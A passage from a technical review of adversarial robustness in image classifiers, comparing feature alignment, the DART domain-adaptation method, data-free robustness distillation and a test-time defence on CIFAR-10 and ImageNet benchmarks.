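Alignment improved both clean and robust accuracy every time, but probably not by closing the transfer gap. A network trained only on photographs has no generated-to-real gap, yet on ImageNet both networks gained more robust accuracy from alignment without generated images than with them. On CIFAR-10, the largest gains also came without generated images, though on a slightly different network. In nine of the ten rows, clean accuracy rose by more points than robust accuracy, whereas a method that specifically repaired robustness would be expected to raise robust accuracy more.

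The results are further evidence that adversarial training does not use all the information in photographs, since the CIFAR-10 diffusion model was trained on the same photographs as the classifier.

The choice of features to align with matters. When Huang and colleagues used features from DINOv3, MAE or CLIP on ImageNet, training collapsed within a few epochs, even with λ as low as 0.1. They also trained a classifier on noisy images, using the same architecture as the diffusion encoder, and aligned with its features. This gave 62.62% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 63.35% without alignment. Features from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was not trained specifically on CIFAR-10, gave 63.60%, a gain small enough to be mostly noise.

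Diffusion features aren't very robust by themselves, either. An earlier method that put a classifier on top of frozen diffusion features had a reported accuracy of 46.0% under AutoAttack. Huang and colleagues found that its accuracy fell to 17.3% when the attack accounted for the method's randomness.

### Unlabelled real images

Someone with a new problem may have plenty of photographs but no labels for them, and still be able to generate labelled images. Unsupervised domain adaptation means learning from a labelled set of images, called the source, to do well on a different, unlabelled set, called the target.

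Wang, Hazimeh and colleagues (2024), in *DART*, extended it to robust accuracy. (They are a different group from the one that trained classifiers on EDM images.) They start from a well-known limit on clean error:

$$\text{clean error}_{T}\ \le\ \text{clean error}_{S}+\tfrac12\,d(S,T)+\gamma(S,T)$$

S is the source and T the target. The divergence d runs from 0 to 2 and measures how well the disagreements between two classifiers can separate source images from target images. The last term, γ, is the lowest total error that a single classifier can achieve on the two sets. γ is large if the sets follow different labelling rules.

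Their new limit has the same ingredients:

$$\text{robust error}_{T}\ \le\ \text{clean error}_{S}+\max_{\tilde T}\big[d(S,\tilde T)+2\gamma(S,\tilde T)\big]+\text{sampling error}$$

T̃ is the target set after an attacker has changed every image, within the budget, to make the bracket as large as possible. The guarantee for robust accuracy is always weaker than the one for clean accuracy because the attacker can add to any existing shift. This agrees with the view that robustness is more sensitive to any shift, but the guarantee is only an upper limit on error, and the actual error may be far below it.

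The limit is probably useless for raw images. A ResNet-18 can tell DDPM images from photographs with 98.3% accuracy. If a pair of classifiers could separate them equally well, d would be about 1.9, and the limit on robust error would be above 100%. DDPM's excellent ARC score doesn't change this, because the attacker in ARC tries to make the two sets look alike, while the attacker in this limit tries to make them look different.

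Domain adaptation gets around this by changing the features. It treats a network as two parts, one that computes features and one that turns them into a label. Training rewards correct labels on the source and penalises features that differ between source and target. DART does this for attacked target images and is also designed to keep γ small, though it can only do so approximately because γ depends on the missing target labels. Controlling the source error, the divergence and γ together usually worked better than controlling only the first two.

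Wang, Hazimeh and colleagues tested DART on four benchmarks with 46 source-target pairs. One benchmark, VisDA, includes transfer from computer renderings to real images, so it is the closest of the four to the generated-to-real setting. DART had higher robust accuracy on average than earlier methods on all four benchmarks, with competitive clean accuracy. The average improvement across 20 pairs of digit datasets was a little over 5.5%, and the largest was 29.2%. These figures are relative, so a 5.5% improvement on 40% robust accuracy would be 2.2 percentage points.

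DART targets the shift more directly than the other remedies here and is the most likely to shrink the gap. Its success is evidence that a mismatch between source and target features causes part of the loss of robustness. But that evidence comes from digits, drawings and renderings, not from images made by modern generators. DART would also be of little use on CIFAR-10, because it would ignore the photographs' labels, which are useful for training.

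### Training without real images

At the other extreme, a company may want a small robust classifier but be unable to use the original training images, for example because they are medical records. If it still has a large robust classifier trained on them, a small network can learn from that. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Out of Thin Air*, call this data-free adversarial robustness distillation. The large network is the teacher and the small one the student:

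1. A generator, which starts out untrained, turns random noise and a class label into an image.
2. The generator learns to make images that the teacher assigns to the requested class, but on which the student's output differs from the teacher's.
3. A ten-step PGD attack perturbs the generated images.
4. The student learns to match the teacher's output on the attacked images.
5. The cycle repeats, with five student updates for every generator update.

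The method also softens the teacher's predictions early in training and sharpens them as the student catches up, so that the task gets harder gradually.

A ResNet-18 trained this way reached 66.44% clean and 32.14% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs. Eight earlier ways of generating the images gave between 20.4% and 27.9% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the new method reached 46.33% clean and 19.19% robust accuracy.

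These results are poor compared with ordinary adversarial training. Sehwag and colleagues list a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 photographs with 82.0% clean and 48.7% robust accuracy. The data-free student is 15.6 points worse on clean images and 16.6 points worse under attack, so it keeps 81% of the clean accuracy but only 66% of the robust accuracy. In probits, however, clean accuracy falls slightly more, by 0.49 compared with 0.43 for robust accuracy. Even with images this unlike photographs, whether robustness suffers more depends on the scale. The training methods also differ, so not all of the loss is due to the images.

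A ResNet-18 trained on a million DDPM images, again with no photographs, reached 53.1% robust accuracy, 21 points more than the data-free student. Both networks learned indirectly from photographs, since DDPM and the teacher were trained on them. But DDPM's images carry information about what photographs look like, while the teacher provides only information about how to classify them. The gap is consistent with both the distance view and the near-training view, since images generated so that one network classifies them confidently and another misclassifies them probably lie far from most photographs.

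Wang, Chen and colleagues tested a rule that puts less weight on whether the teacher recognises an image when the teacher is already confident. Adding it raised clean accuracy from 58.4% to 64.4% and robust accuracy from 24.0% to 29.9%, about 6 points each. So less clear-cut images trained a better student, whereas the analysis by Ouyang and colleagues favours classes that are further apart. Clear images may help only as long as they stay varied, and a generator trained to raise the teacher's confidence can easily lose that variety.

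Another option is to skip robust training and repair images at test time. *DAD* (2022) describes a defence that detects attacked images and removes the fine detail that contains much of the perturbation. Without any training data, it raised an ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 from 0% to 37.37% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.02 points. That beats the data-free student on both robust and clean accuracy, but defences of this general kind have often failed against attackers who know about them, and Gowal and colleagues list several that such adaptive attacks have broken. The result is also irrelevant to the transfer gap, because the classifier never learns robustness from generated images.
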